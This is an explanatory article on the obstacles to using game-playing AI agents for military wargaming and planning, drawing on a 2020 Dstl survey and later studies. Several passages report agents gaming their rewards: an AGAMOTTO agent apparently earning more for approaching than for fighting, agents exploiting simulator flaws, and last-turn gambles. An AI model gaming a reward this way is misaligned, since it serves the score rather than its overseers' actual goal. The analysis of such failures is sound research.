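# Obstacles to using game-playing AI for real military strategy and planning

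## Game-playing agents and the military planning problem

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game by learning, search or both. Between 2016 and 2019, such agents beat or matched the best human players at the board game Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and armed forces began to ask whether the same methods could play military wargames, draft plans or advise commanders. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, reporting on their work in fiscal year 2020, took the two video-game results as a sign that such AI could help command real operations. China's People's Liberation Army drew a similar conclusion from Go and poker, according to Black and Darken (2024) of the US Naval Postgraduate School. One Chinese wargaming system, AlphaWar, was inspired by the StarCraft II agent. Little of the success in games has carried over to military planning so far,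 for reasons that recur across attempts.

### How a game-playing agent works

An agent plays in a loop. At each step it receives an observation of the game and picks an action; the game then moves on and returns a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In most recent agents the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Reinforcement learning adjusts those values by trial and error so that the agent collects more reward over time. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, gives the standard definition of the quantity to maximise:

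$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. In Go, the only natural reward is the win or loss at the end. For longer games, developers often add small rewards along the way, such as for gathering resources.

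The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play it plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does and no human has to play millions of games. But training can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, each time forgetting how to beat what it beat before. Playing against a mixture of past versions helps, but DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II.

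Search is the older way to choose a move. Since the 1950s, chess programs have used a search function to look ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function to score each resulting position (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). Go has too many possible continuations for this approach, so from 2006 Go programs turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples them. Each round follows a promising line of play, adds one new position to the search tree, estimates its value, and updates the average result of every move leading to it. Later rounds go mostly to moves with good averages and sometimes to moves that the program has hardly tried. When its search time runs out, the program plays the move that has done best.

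Looking ahead this way requires a forward model, a simulator that the program can copy mid-game and run from that point. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) points out that plain reinforcement learning doesn't need to copy the simulator mid-game, because it can play whole games from the start, but it still needs a simulator fast enough to play a great many of them.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learning with search. One network proposed moves, another evaluated positions, and a tree search used both, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The training combined human expert games with self-play. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 and then, in March 2016, beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1, when experts had thought such a result at least ten years away. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents,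 beat the Dota 2 world champions OG on 13 April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit very large-scale self-play over ten months of training. The match rules barred some items and allowed only a fraction of the game's characters, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. DeepMind reported in October 2019 that AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, had reached the top "Grandmaster" league with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. AlphaStar used no tree search, and its training began from a policy that imitated human games and already beat 84 per cent of players. Its result was a ranking, not a title match win, and one professional, Grzegorz Komincz, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

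### Wargames, simulators and courses of action

A wargame is a structured game of conflict, played without moving real forces, in which people make decisions for opposing sides and, in the words of the US joint planning doctrine that Black and Darken cite, "respond to the consequences of those decisions". It may use a paper map with counters or a detailed virtual battlefield, and its purpose may be anything from training officers to choosing between two pieces of equipment. An umpire, a computer, or dice and a rule book can determine what happens when the sides meet, a process wargamers call adjudication.

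A combat simulator plays out a battle by computer. Its combat model determines who detects whom, whose fire hits and what is left of each unit. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes simulators from recreational games by purpose, since simulators are built for realism and used for planning. In practice the two overlap. In July 2019 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced a contract worth up to £1.5 million with the publisher of *Command* and *Flashpoint Campaigns*, two strategy games on general sale. Dstl's *Commercial Gaming Industry Offers Creative Solutions to Defence Analysts* adds that the laboratory's own simulations and manual wargames remained vital.

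A course of action is a candidate plan that says what each force does, where and when. A commander's staff typically drafts several, works through the enemy's likely replies to each, and recommends one. Attempts to automate this work are older than AlphaGo. In the early 2000s the US research agency DARPA ran a project called RAID to anticipate enemy plans and propose friendly actions, and Goecks and colleagues report that game-solving algorithms did best among the techniques it explored. But RAID and similar tools needed a rigid description of the problem, and every new weapon or tactic meant rewriting it by hand, which was slow and expensive. Much of reinforcement learning's appeal was that an agent might learn the problem from simulated experience, with little manual programming.

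### Three kinds of transfer

The claim that game-playing AI "transfers" to military use can mean that an agent can play a computer wargame, propose plans to a staff, or advise a real operation. An agent's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next.

In a computer wargame, the agent takes a player's seat and the software keeps score. Goecks and colleagues built a brigade-scale scenario, *TigerClaw*, with StarCraft II's map editor and ran a similar test in OpSim, a military simulator. They report that trained agents clearly outperformed both human players and baselines that followed military doctrine. This kind of transfer can therefore work, but because the software determines the score, an agent could succeed even if the software represented war very inaccurately.

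A military staff has the harder task of planning for its own terrain and enemy before the planning time runs out. Corbett recently tested whether an agent could do this with AGAMOTTO, a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute. The agent directed a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village in California, with small arms only. It had to produce an answer within six hours on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. With the simulation at 50 times normal speed, the first run finished in 3.8 hours. The agent's rewards had levelled off by then, but its squad never destroyed the enemy. None of the five variants Corbett tried produced an acceptable ratio of enemy killed to friendly soldiers surviving.

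Corbett puts this down to the agent settling early on a mediocre route. The reward figures hint at another cause. The three variants that collected the most reward recorded no casualties on either side, and the agent earned 0.002 points for each decision that took it closer to the enemy. Over an episode of up to 5,000 steps that could add up to as much as 10 points, against 5 for destroying the enemy squad. The agent may have found that approaching paid better than fighting. (Language models can now also draft courses of action quickly, as *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) notes.)

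In a real operation, no score shows whether advice was good. Reports may be late or false, the enemy is not a program, and nobody can rerun the operation. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study from the research institute RAND, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared games with military command tasks and found their characteristics very different. They argue that game-playing algorithms reach superhuman strength by exploiting regularity, which nature and the adversary disrupt in military tasks. Black and Darken, who favour more investment in AI for wargaming, also call winning games only a first step towards showing that an agent can give planners and commanders useful advice.

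### The 2020 survey for Dstl

Dstl, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, commissioned the survey by Goodman and colleagues because it and its international partners wanted AI to make wargames faster, cheaper or better. Dstl asked which techniques from recent academic work apply to wargames, and which problems in actual wargames current AI can handle. The survey covered only wargames adjudicated by computer, so its conclusions concern playing wargames and using them in analysis. It did not assess advice during a live operation.

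To answer, the three academics compared wargames with the environments that AI researchers commonly use, among them chess and Go, Atari games, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and a robot-control simulator. They used 14 features. Some describe the size of the problem: the available actions, the branching of play, the number of decisions and the number of possible states. Others cover what a player can observe, how information flows, and how much depends on chance. The rest concern how a player wins, how often rewards arrive, what the opponent is like, and how far scenarios, objectives and the two sides vary. The ratings were rough, on a three-step scale from similar to dissimilar. A few of the features show where the differences lie:

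| Feature | Go | StarCraft II | A wargame such as *Command* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player sees | The whole board | Own units and whatever they can see | Own units and whatever they can see |
| Result | Win or loss | Win or loss | A scale of victory points |
| Starting position | Always the same | Varies with map and race | Varies with every scenario |
| Objective | Fixed | Fixed | Differs by scenario and may change during play |
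| The two sides | Same pieces, same aim | Different units, similar start, same aim | Different forces, positions and aims |

In the comparison, StarCraft II and Dota 2 were the most similar to wargames overall, and the robot simulator was the least similar. In every game compared, including the commercial wargames, a player immediately sees whatever any unit sees, whereas a real commander depends on the reports that units manage to send back.

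Goodman and colleagues concluded that many wargames are "not fundamentally harder" than StarCraft played at a high standard. But wargames differ from StarCraft, and there are too many kinds for anyone to afford a DeepMind-sized effort on each. They judged AI better suited to scenarios that are smaller and depend less on a strategic master plan. They considered a submarine hunt with two or three destroyers tractable, as well as a company-level attack to take and hold an objective. An amphibious assault on a large archipelago with sea and air support was less suitable, especially as a first project. Using AI for large wargames in which many teams must communicate was not realistic in the near future, because it would require breakthroughs in coordination and in modelling restricted information.

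These were expert judgements, not experimental results, and they applied only if someone first rebuilt the wargames with a clean interface for AI and, ideally, a forward model. Existing wargames were often slow and had neither, so the survey's main recommendation was a new software framework. AGAMOTTO's failure with ten soldiers is not a fair test of the survey's claim about company attacks, because Corbett's agent observed only its own coordinates and those of its objective, while Goodman and colleagues wanted agents to receive a structured description of units and to draw on ready-made tactical scripts. Still, six years on, the easy end of the survey's range has proved harder than it sounded. In early 2022, Dstl used its *Serapis Tasking Form* to order a further review, on wargames where the opponent is partly hidden and its intent unclear.

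### An invented example: the river crossing

The following case is fictional and much simpler than a real operation. A Blue brigade of 12 companies has 72 hours to cross a river, at either a northern or a southern site. The map has 400 hexes (six-sided cells). Blue gives orders every 6 hours, starting at hour 0, for a total of 12 rounds. Red has 10 companies, and Blue does not know where they are.

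For a game-playing agent the state would be the position and condition of all 22 companies, and the observation would be Blue's own 12 plus any Red companies they have detected. An action would be one full set of orders to the brigade. With a forward model, the staff could stop the simulated crossing at hour 30, copy it, and run it on twice, once with the reserve sent north and once with it sent south. The recurring obstacles all turn up even in this small case:

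- Twelve companies on 400 hexes can receive far more combinations of orders than any program could list.
- An agent may need a huge number of simulated crossings to learn from, and many military simulators are too slow to supply them.
- The simulator's results may never have undergone validation against real crossings, so a plan that wins on the screen could fail on the river.
- An agent will use whatever wins, including a simulator exploit such as ferrying companies under fire because the combat model undercounts losses on the water.
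- The commander wants the brigade across and still fit to fight, and no one number obviously captures that.
- Blue cannot see most of Red's companies, and the ones it does see may be there to mislead it.
- Red's commanders will adapt once they notice how Blue tends to cross rivers.
- Records of real brigade crossings are few, and so are recorded games between skilled officers.
- A commander who must answer for the losses will ask why the agent prefers the northern site, and a neural network's output contains no reasons.

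## Deciding what the agent is for

Suppose the staff planning the river crossing had an agent that won more simulated crossings than any officer. Whether it would help depends on why they are simulating the crossing. To find out how badly Red could hurt the plan, they would want the strongest Red player available. To train a new brigade commander, they would want an opponent that fights roughly as Red's officers do, because habits learned against an unrealistic opponent may fail against the real one. To compare two bridging vehicles, they would want a consistent player that uses both equally well. An agent trained only to win suits the first purpose, but it could mislead the trainee and distort the comparison.

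In Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Strategies unveiled* (2025), an interviewee from the UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub warned that a wargame cannot be used to answer just any question, and that asking a bad question produces a bad answer. Both warnings also apply to wargames played by AI.

### Purposes and the players they need

In their survey, Goodman and colleagues sort military wargames into four types. The largest is planned force testing, in which tens to hundreds of people in several commands play through logistics, diplomacy, access to the theatre and the aftermath as well as the fighting. A river crossing would be one event among many. The sponsor wants to learn where the force as a whole breaks down, which depends largely on how the commands deal with one another. An agent would have to take orders, report and negotiate like a staff officer, so Goodman and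 colleagues think that for now AI could help only with parts of the umpires' work.

Plan variation testing runs one plan several times to find the decisions that most affect its outcome. Blue's agent has to keep roughly to the plan, or the staff will learn little about it. If the staff can write doctrine as rules of the game, the software can block any order that breaks them. For a specific plan, Goodman and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for staying close to it, but less than for winning. The agent then departs from the plan mainly where following it would lose, and analysts can study those points. *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that considers only doctrinally relevant changes to a course of action, which also keeps its running time manageable. However, such a tool cannot find a good plan that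 falls outside doctrine.

Concept and force development starts from something new, such as a rifle or an autonomous vehicle, and explores how a force might use it. It helps here if an agent doesn't follow doctrine, and Goodman and colleagues call these games particularly suitable for AI. The sponsor wants a range of workable tactics rather than one winning strategy, so the agents have to differ from one another.

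Procurement games help a buyer choose between a few pieces of equipment, under tight control and with many repetitions. Ideally, analysts would change the equipment alone, then the doctrine alone, then both. Testing a new bridging vehicle this way takes four sets of runs, including a baseline with the old vehicle and old doctrine. The agents need to be equally skilled with each vehicle, or the measured difference will partly reflect differences between agents. Agents are attractive for these games because repeated runs are inexpensive. According to the survey, the main difficulty is holding them to realistic doctrine.

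A fifth purpose is education. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes training games as a safe place to practise, experiment and fail. The aim is to prepare the trainee, so who wins hardly matters, and the trainee needs an opponent that is believable and beatable. *Wargaming Preferences* (Rosen and Kerr, 2024) reports that students at the US Naval War College considered the game *War at Sea* a valuable way to learn, though this doesn't show how well they later command. An agent can also work on the trainee's side, moving individual units once a human has given the high-level order. Goodman and colleagues recommend this as an early project because it saves experts' time and doesn't require the agent to devise strategy.

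A game can give commanders experience of making decisions or information for making them. One game can do both, but the handbook repeats the 1966 advice of Francis McHugh of the Naval War College to choose one as the primary purpose. British organisations divide along similar lines. In Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Wargaming wisdom* (2024), an instructor explains that the Hub handles education and training, with some experimentation, while Dstl's Defence Wargaming Centre concentrates on analysis.

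### Playing the game and playing the problem

Human players often "play the game" when the sponsor wants them to "play the problem", which means they exploit the fact that it is a game. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, recalls that Blue players in Cold War games commonly lost amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. No real lives were at stake, no subordinate commanders were there to protest, and there was no "tomorrow" to plan for after the last move. In the river crossing, Blue could commit its whole reserve to the crossing in round 12, because there is no round 13 in which Red counter-attacks.

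Goodman and colleagues think AI agents are particularly prone to this kind of last-turn gamble unless designers specify the reward carefully. An umpire can tell an officer to take the problem seriously, but an agent learns only from the score. Some purposes also require a credible player, one that obeys orders from above and follows its side's standard procedures even when breaking them would give it an advantage.

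An AI opponent can play well without behaving as a real adversary would. After an Arctic wargame with NATO defence attachés, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University, concluded that AI adversaries can produce highly rationalised behaviour, which in some circumstances underrepresents leaders' psychology, their regime's incentives and political volatility. This evidence comes from one event, but the conclusion is plausible because a Red player that always calculates well is a poor stand-in for a government that doesn't. A planner may still want such a player in order to see the worst that Red could do. techUK's *AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support tool* (2024), an industry proposal, suggests using AI opponents to identify both likely and possible Red responses to a commander's plan. It would help the commander to know whether a given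 response is likely or only possible.

### The case for human players

Many wargamers have a deeper objection to machine players. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, holds that a computer program is not in itself a wargame, because wargames require human players. Appleget, Kline and Burks complain that too many people in the US Department of Defense mistake wargames for computer combat simulations, when "wargaming is about human decision-making".

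Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, give a reason to treat the objection as more than a dispute over a word. They argue that games work by giving players a "synthetic experience". Unlike someone reading a story, a player has to make choices, explain them to others and deal with the consequences, and so carries some of the experience into later decisions. Their main example is the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s, which helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that, because of the games, nothing in that war had surprised the Navy except the kamikaze attacks. If Perla and McGrady are right, having two agents play the river crossing overnight would produce results by morning but would not make any officer better at commanding a crossing.

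Perla and McGrady's evidence is suggestive at best. It draws on literary theory and some psychology, and they concede that one experiment they cite "doesn't prove much". They also note that a 2004 game at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina. A vivid game can also teach something false. In *Dark Winter*, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, each case infected ten more people, a rate Perla and McGrady regard as greatly exaggerated. Sam Nunn, the former senator who played the president, afterwards told Congress how desperate the players had been.

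Human play may prepare people well and still be weak evidence about the world. Rubel calls the knowledge it produces "indicative" because it points to possibilities and possible causes without proving them. He describes a Naval War College game in 2000 in which the directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to decide fast and aggressively. Blue struck first and won overwhelmingly, and the victory was credited afterwards to networked "speed of command". Rubel calls results of this kind "valid-looking garbage", and he rejects that explanation because the leadership had behaved so unrealistically.

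People also matter because somebody has to act on the result. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34. A shipping model could have produced that figure, but according to the UK handbook, the game's results changed policy in large part because one of its architects had them raised in Parliament.

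### What thousands of runs add

Most wargames are played only once, and luck can decide a single game. Rubel describes a small Red force that inflicted heavy losses on a larger Blue fleet after five lucky dice rolls in a row, at odds of about three in ten thousand. Goodman and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a lucky missile sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier in 2 to 5 per cent of games. A staff that can run only three human games has a 6 to 14 per cent chance of seeing that at least once. In 1,000 machine runs, it would happen about 20 to 50 times, often enough to measure.

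AI also makes it easy for designers to write a series of openings for a game, so that a single starting position doesn't decide the finding. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a game that opens with China fully mobilised and US forces out of position, which China always wins.

In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), James Moorhouse, a wargaming practitioner in Australia, argues that a fair amount of what wargamers call best practice was a response to cost. They ran one game with one group on one branch because they could afford no more. Now they could run a scenario thousands of times by machine before any people play, and then hold a few well-designed human games on the branches that matter. Players would use those games to examine decisions already identified as important in the machine runs, and the games would no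 longer have to show what might happen overall. Moorhouse bases this on professional experience, offers no data, and warns that AI models produce adjudications that sound right but are wrong.

How far the argument applies depends on what the staff don't know. Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley that separates several kinds of uncertainty. Some comes from chance, either in where things start or in how a fight turns out, and some from the free choices of an opponent. The worst kind is "structural" uncertainty, where important parts of the problem are so poorly understood that nobody can define it properly. Thousands of runs deal well with chance, but they deal with an opponent's choices only as far as the agents try what a real enemy would try, and they do almost nothing about structural uncertainty. If the combat model leaves out the mud on the northern bank, every simulated crossing leaves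 it out too, and the "full range of outcomes" won't include the ones mud could cause.

A human game with the same rules has the same gap, but an officer at the table may point out that the bank floods in March. Rubel lists players' objections to the scenario among the nuisances of wargaming, since players often raise them to excuse a coming defeat. These objections also provide a check on the scenario that is missing when two agents play each other. Stephen Worman draws a similar boundary in Defense One (2025). He argues that AI can extend wargaming where other tools supply clear measures and a way to cross-check results, but that using it to impersonate an enemy decision-maker risks a "mirage of knowledge".

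### Methods for finding different strategies

Running one agent a thousand times shows how luck affects one strategy, but concept development needs a variety of strategies. Goodman and colleagues list several methods of searching for them.

Multi-objective search drops the single score. Suppose a search has found four crossing plans:

| Plan | Companies lost | Hours to cross |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 |
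| B | 5 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 50 |
| D | 5 | 55 |

Plan D is worse than C on both counts, so nobody would choose it. The other three plans make up the Pareto front, because any one of them that is better than another on one count is worse on the other. In general, if $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the objectives to maximise, plan $x$ dominates plan $y$ when $f_i(x) \ge f_i(y)$ for every $i$, with strict inequality for at least one $i$. The front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates.

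Goodman and colleagues describe the front as the policies that come out best under some weighting of the objectives, such as 80 per cent on casualties and 20 per cent on fuel. That definition is slightly too narrow, because it leaves out plans like C. Under any weighting that ranks C above B, saving one company is worth more than 20 hours. A then ranks higher still, since it saves two more companies than C for only 10 more hours, so no weighting selects C. But a commander who can accept losing four companies and must be across within 54 hours needs C, and a search that only tries weightings would miss it.

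MAP-Elites sorts plans into a grid. For the crossing, one axis could be the share of the brigade sent north, and the other the hour of the first landing. The program runs a plan in the simulator and notes which cell it falls into. It keeps the plan if the cell is empty or if the plan does better than the one already there. Then it copies a stored plan, changes it at random and runs the new version. After many thousands of rounds, the grid holds the best plan found for each style of crossing, including styles the staff might never have considered. A cell that stays empty may mean that style isn't feasible.

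Niching keeps a population of strategies from becoming too alike. In one version, each opponent is worth one point, split equally among all the strategies that beat it. If 20 strategies can beat each of eight opponents, a strategy that beats all eight earns 8/20, or 0.4 points. A strategy that beats only two opponents, but is the only one to beat them, earns 2 points and survives despite its poor overall record.

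Even then, a large collection of strategies may contain many near-copies. Nash averaging checks for this by treating the results of a tournament between the strategies as a game and solving for the best mixture to play. The few strategies in the mixture capture most of the real variety, and a weak strategy can no longer look strong by beating many similar weak opponents.

These methods widen the search only within limits that people set. Analysts choose the objectives and the dimensions of the grid, so a tactic that differs in a way they didn't anticipate may never get its own cell.

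### Uses that don't take a player's seat

Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, consider games about conflict with states that have weapons of mass destruction and other advanced capabilities. They want AI to help human players and the software agents in simulations understand how an adversary might see the situation, given that the adversary also has uncertainty and false impressions. In the river crossing, such a system might offer two readings of Red, one in which Red thinks the northern crossing is a feint and another in which Red thinks Blue intends to drive on to the capital. Blue's staff would then plan with both in mind, whereas a stronger game-playing agent would give them only Red's best move.

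This seems to conflict with Goodman and colleagues, who thought a two-sided wargame didn't need elaborate models of the opponent's mind if one side's gain was roughly the other's loss. They thought such models were useful mainly when the sides also have some reason to cooperate. The wars Davis and Bracken discuss are of that kind, because escalation could end in a catastrophe with no winner, which both sides want to avoid. A reward that records only which side won cannot represent that outcome.

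Knack and Powell (2023) take a still broader view in *Artificial Intelligence in Wargaming*, a Dstl-funded study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. They sort many AI techniques by the stage of a wargame they could help with: design, execution, analysis or logistics. A machine player could help only with execution. Knack and Powell also discuss procurement and approvals, which a better algorithm won't speed up, and one of their four main recommendations is for research into what kind of knowledge wargames produce, to guide the design of AI tools. Moorhouse's experience in 2026 fits this broader view. Agreeing the problem with the sponsor, getting approvals and waiting for somebody to act on the report usually slowed the work more than building the game did.

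### From purpose to agent

| Purpose | What the sponsor needs | Suitable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned force testing | Where the whole force breaks down | Human players, with AI for small parts of the umpires' work |
| Plan variation testing | The decisions on which a plan turns | Blue held to the plan or to doctrine, against a strong Red |
| Concept and force development | A spread of workable tactics | Many varied agents, free of doctrine |
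| Procurement | A measured difference between options | Equally skilled agents under the same doctrine, over many runs |
| Education and training | Better-practised commanders | A human-like, beatable opponent, or a helper that moves the trainee's units |

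## Describing an operation as a game: actions, time and levels of command

Once a staff knows what it wants an agent for, someone has to describe the operation as a game. The designer decides what the software will record about the situation (the state), which orders a player may give (the actions) and when the player may give them (the decision points). The agent can't use anything the designer leaves out, however long it trains. If the list of orders for the river crossing doesn't include building a decoy bridge, the agent will never build one. But every addition makes the game larger, and a designer who tries to include everything soon has a game too large to search or learn.

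### Choosing the turns

In *Command: Modern Air/Naval Operations*, a player can give an order at any second. *Flashpoint Campaigns*, a land warfare game, has a command cycle in which the player enters orders for all units at a few set points, then watches 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting while the software's AI decides when each unit moves, attacks or retreats. Goodman and colleagues consider this difference between low-level and high-level control more important than the size of either game.

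The river crossing, with orders every six hours, follows the *Flashpoint* pattern. If Red counter-attacks at hour 7, Blue's companies must act on their hour-6 orders until hour 12. Hourly orders would let Blue react sooner, but the agent would have 72 decision points instead of 12, with many more decisions between an early order and the final result.

Real operations don't proceed in turns of any length. The US Air Force plans air operations on a 72-hour cycle, yet according to Walsh and colleagues, 20 to 40 per cent of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between conception and execution. In more recent conflicts, staffs planned most missions outside the cycle.

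### How fast the numbers grow

For each game in their survey, Goodman and colleagues estimated the largest number of actions a player can choose from at one decision, and the number of decisions a player makes in a game:

| Game | Actions at one decision | Decisions in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $10^2$ to $10^3$ | $10^0$ to $10^1$ |
| Dota 2 | $10^5$ | more than $10^5$ |
| StarCraft II | $10^8$, or more than $10^{10}$ | more than $10^5$ |
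| *Command* | more than $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ |
| *Flashpoint Campaigns* | more than $10^{10}$ | $10^0$ to $10^1$ |

StarCraft II has two figures because $10^8$ counts the places a human could click, while the larger number counts orders to units. Goodman and colleagues recommend using orders for wargames, where an agent doesn't need to learn to use a mouse. Two of the decision counts look wrong. A Go player makes around 100 moves in a game, far more than ten. The count for *Command* assumes at most one action a second for two to three hours, which should give about $10^4$.

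A single unit can have a large number of possible actions. In *Flashpoint Campaigns*, a move order can include up to three waypoints as well as a destination, and each can be any hex on the map. One unit on a map of 100 hexes therefore has $100^4$, or $10^8$, possible paths. The river crossing has 400 hexes, so the same kind of order would give each company about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ paths, and the 12 companies together about $10^{125}$ combinations in a single round.

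Suppose, then, that the designer allows each company only 10 possible orders. In general, if $n$ units have $b$ orders each and the game lasts $T$ rounds, the player has

$$b^n \text{ joint orders per round and } (b^n)^T = b^{nT} \text{ sequences of orders.}$$

Blue has 12 companies, each with 10 possible orders, so it has $10^{12}$ possible joint orders per round and $10^{144}$ possible sequences over 12 rounds. Hourly rounds would raise the number of sequences to $10^{864}$. Including Red's choices, with 10 companies and 10 possible orders each, multiplies the possibilities in every round by $10^{10}$.

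A program can play a game well even when the number of possible games is huge. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and games last around 150 moves, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible games, far more than Blue's sequences. AlphaGo coped partly because a program can list every legal move in Go and score each one. No program can do that with $10^{12}$ joint orders, but much of the standard software assumes that every action can be listed. OpenSpiel, a library of games and algorithms led by a DeepMind researcher, gives the agent a list of available actions at each turn, which works for up to a few hundred actions. Goodman and colleagues warn that many algorithms sample from such a list and, unless adapted, fail when it is effectively endless.

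The raw count also exaggerates the difficulty. Moving a Go stone by one point can change the result of the game, but moving a company by a few metres usually changes very little. Goodman and colleagues therefore call wargames "locally continuous", and they argue that the number of possible states is a poor measure of a wargame's difficulty. A company that steps out of a wood into full view of the enemy is an exception. Still, most of the $10^{12}$ joint orders are near-copies of one another, and an agent can ignore many of them if the designer can tell which ones matter.

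### Scripted tactics

Replacing detailed orders with ready-made tactics, an approach called action abstraction, can shorten the list. Suppose the staff group the 12 companies into three battalions of four, and each battalion chooses among four tactics: cross in the north, cross in the south, feint, or hold. A short program, called a script, turns the chosen tactic into orders for each company. Blue now has $4^3 = 64$ joint choices per round and $64^{12}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, sequences in all. Checking every sequence at a million a second would still take about 150 million years, but a program can easily list and compare 64 choices. With a forward model, the staff could try each choice 100 times in 6,400 runs.

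The agent can't consider any plan that the scripts can't express. A battalion can no longer send three companies north while the fourth guards the engineers, unless somebody wrote that into a script. If the best plan needs such a split, the agent won't find it, and the results won't show the staff that a better plan existed. A badly written script can also mislead the staff. If the feint script moves companies so clumsily that Red never reacts, the agent will learn that feints are useless.

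Goodman and colleagues think scripts are often worth the loss of flexibility. They estimate that scripts such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar" can speed up learning or planning by orders of magnitude, while the agent can still use a script where an expert wouldn't. The agent can also regain some flexibility by learning a script's settings, such as the odds required before attacking. Another method starts from the scripts' recommendations and uses the remaining computing time to refine orders for units close to the enemy, where small changes matter most. In competitions on MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, which included some maps the competitors hadn't seen, the winners tended to choose among scripts for different units. OpenAI Five also used scripts for some decisions, including the order in which its heroes bought items.

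### Orders unit by unit

Alternatively, the agent can keep the detailed orders but choose them for one company at a time. It then needs 120 scores per round, 10 for each company, instead of $10^{12}$.

In a combinatorial multi-armed bandit, one of the methods in the survey, the program keeps an average result for each order to each company and for each complete set of orders it has tried. On each trial run, it either repeats the best complete set so far or builds a new one by choosing each company's order separately, mostly favouring orders with good averages. After many trials, it plays the best set it has found.

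The value of an order to one company depends on the orders to the others. Suppose the ferry can carry four companies per round and jams if more arrive. "Go to the ferry" may have a good average result for every company, so all 12 may choose it. The averages for complete sets of orders help correct this, but only for the sets the program has tried. A designer can also group nearby companies and plan for each group together. This accounts for the jam at the ferry but misses any link between the two crossing sites.

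Goodman and colleagues accept that separate plans will usually be worse than one plan for the whole force, but separate plans need far less computation and may be closer to how real units operate. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 with a copy of the same network for each of its five heroes and no manager above them, while AlphaStar used one central network for all its units. Neither design is an obvious fit for a brigade commander, who has to coordinate more than five subordinates but does not normally direct every vehicle.

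### Managers and workers

Armies deal with the same problem through a chain of command, and researchers have copied it. In a "feudal" design, a manager network sets goals at a slow pace, and worker networks choose actions at a faster pace and receive reward for reaching those goals. The manager doesn't have to plan the workers' individual actions, and the workers can pursue a goal without information about its purpose. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where ordinary reinforcement learning scored very low, a manager network learned to set useful sub-goals such as picking up a key. For the river crossing, the manager might order a battalion to hold the northern bank by hour 24 and leave the choice of route to the worker.

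In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) designed a hierarchy like this for combat units, with a commander, managers and operators. The commander sets sub-goals for the managers, the managers assign areas and tasks, and each operator moves a single unit. Their test bed was Atlatl, a deliberately simple turn-based simulation on a hex board, with scores based on kills, losses and holding cities.

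Each level receives a different version of the map. On a board of 20 by 20 hexes, the commander receives only a 5-by-5 grid of totals, which can show that a block contains three Red units but not whether they are all at the bridge. An operator receives a 7-by-7 window centred on its own unit. The inner part shows the nearby hexes exactly, and the outer ring summarises everything beyond them, giving less weight to distant units. Black and Darken planned to train one level at a time from the bottom up while holding the others fixed, since a manager cannot learn which goals work if its operators keep changing their behaviour.

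The smaller view lowered scores only slightly in an early test on a 10-by-10 board, with two to four units a side and the same starting position every time. Over 1,000 games, an agent given the whole board averaged 1,096 points, an agent given the window averaged 1,071, and a scripted agent averaged 814. When the starting positions varied, agents given the window learned faster than the agent given the whole board.

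*Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a doctoral dissertation (Black, 2024), then tested the other parts. One experiment combined four scripted agents with four learned ones. Before each move, a separate neural network for each agent predicted the final score if that agent played the rest of the game, and the agent with the highest prediction made the move. On a 5-by-5 board with two to four units a side, the combination averaged 130.5 points over 100,000 games, while the best single agent, a script, averaged 80.3. The best learned agent averaged 21.8, and the combination chose a script for about three-quarters of its moves. The predictions assumed that Red would follow one particular script, as it did in the test, so the gain might shrink against a different opponent.

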